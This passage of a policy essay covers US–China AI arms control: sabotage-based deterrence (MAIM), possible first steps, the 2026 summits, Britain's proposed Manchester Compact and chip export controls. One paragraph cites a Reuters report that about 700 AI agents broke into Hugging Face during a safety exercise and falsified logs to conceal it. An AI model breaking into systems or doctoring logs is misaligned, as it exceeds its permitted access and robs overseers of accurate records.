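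One objection is that the first disaster to convince developers to accept limits might also be irreversible. The failure of the Baruch Plan within a few years of the bombing of Hiroshima also suggests that fear alone is not enough. Boudreaux's argument can account for this, because the United States still had a nuclear monopoly and so the vulnerability was not mutual.

A more serious problem is that the same danger may lead one government to slow down and another to speed up. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If a government fears its rival's AI more than losing control of its own, a frightening incident will make it speed up. Accidents are more likely than attacks to produce restraint, because they can happen without an enemy.

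Voice of America (VOA) cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. Paul Triolo, an American consultant, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the planned US–China warning channel. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

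### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, if any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government would expect this and so would not try. The idea is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or admit inspectors.

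Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it is harder than nuclear deterrence because of the timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. That means finding a project its rival is trying to hide and deciding how much progress is too much. If it waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts on a false alarm, it has attacked a nuclear-armed state for no reason. The target could respond by spreading its chips across secret sites, which would make them harder for inspectors to count under any later agreement.

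Seth Baum and colleagues propose almost the opposite use of deterrence from MAIM. In Hatz's summary, they argue that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If that threat works, it also deters the sabotage that MAIM requires. The two proposals are compatible only if both sides agree on which projects are legitimate, which is much of what a treaty would have to settle.

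Fear of sabotage might still help negotiations. A government worried about an attack on its data centres could offer to open them to inspection in return for a promise not to attack them.

### What a government could do first

An AI version of the 1991 exchange between Bush and Gorbachev might include some of the following steps, some of which would be easier for a rival to see than others.

| Possible first step | What the rival could see |
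|---|---|
| Pause a large training run | almost nothing without access to the site |
| Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | the promise, but not the software |
| Publish reports of serious AI incidents | the reports, but not what they omit |
| Postpone a large data centre | an empty building site in satellite images |
| Allow exports of more advanced chips | the deliveries |

A pause in AI development can reassure a rival only if the rival can observe it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government that thought its rival only 40 percent likely to show restraint kept arming. If a government with the same doubts sees no change in its rival's AI development, it will continue its own, and only the side that paused will give up progress.

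The tactical warheads of 1991 were just as hard to see, but neither side would have gained much by secretly keeping them, whereas an AI developer might gain a great deal by secretly resuming training.

By Kydd's reasoning, a first step convinces a rival only if it is visible and requires a real sacrifice. Postponing a data centre meets both conditions, although the developer might rent computing power elsewhere. A government that promises to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions gives up little if it never wanted to use AI that way. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits.

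### The diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI safeguards at a summit in Beijing in May. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Keeping these groups away from powerful AI is an easier goal than mutual restraint because it does not require either government to fall behind the other.

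Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the two main agreements, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet has nearly the same wording but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for human control.

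Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even exchanging testing methods can be sensitive. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviewed, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust because each side may expose sensitive information.

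Russia joined a separate discussion with China and the United States about AI in nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report of 11 November that the three countries were considering a joint commitment to restrict this use of AI. According to 최's *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, their officials discussed keeping the final decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands and banning AI-enabled cyberattacks meant to disrupt nuclear command systems. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* adds that Russia was wary of formal restrictions because they could limit its military freedom of action.

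The declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued in Shenzhen on 19 November does not mention AI. Its four points, as published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could later include AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

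Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major military action. Like the 1991 initiatives, the understanding is unverified and probably requires neither side to give up something it wants.

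Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
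- independent experts check how developers manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims is a numerical limit, so a country could sign without accepting a cap on its most powerful systems. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, though he acknowledges that the world cannot wait that long to act. American support will be harder to secure. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. China says it wants a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'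 for global governance*.

### Chip controls in place of mutual restraint

The United States restricts China's AI development but not its own. It bars Chinese buyers from the most advanced American AI chips, and Nvidia's H200 is the best they can get under export licences, according to TechRadar. In November it added restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A treaty would require the United States to accept limits too, whereas export controls mainly cost it sales.

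Chip controls may give the United States bargaining power. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing safeguards because of the American lead, Lawder reported. Similarly, in the INF talks, the Soviet Union accepted the zero option only after American missiles had arrived in Europe. But the United States had offered from the start to give up those missiles in return. The controls will not work the same way unless American officials are willing to trade them for something.

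They also give China a reason to make its own chips. Chinese orders for the H200 have dropped, which Bessent attributes to China's efforts to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose this leverage, and inspectors will find it harder to track chips from the factory under any later agreement.

Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, countries that regulated their most advanced AI would share its benefits and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. China would have something to gain by joining, but the countries that already lead in chips would probably write the rules. Critics have long objected to a similar imbalance in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.
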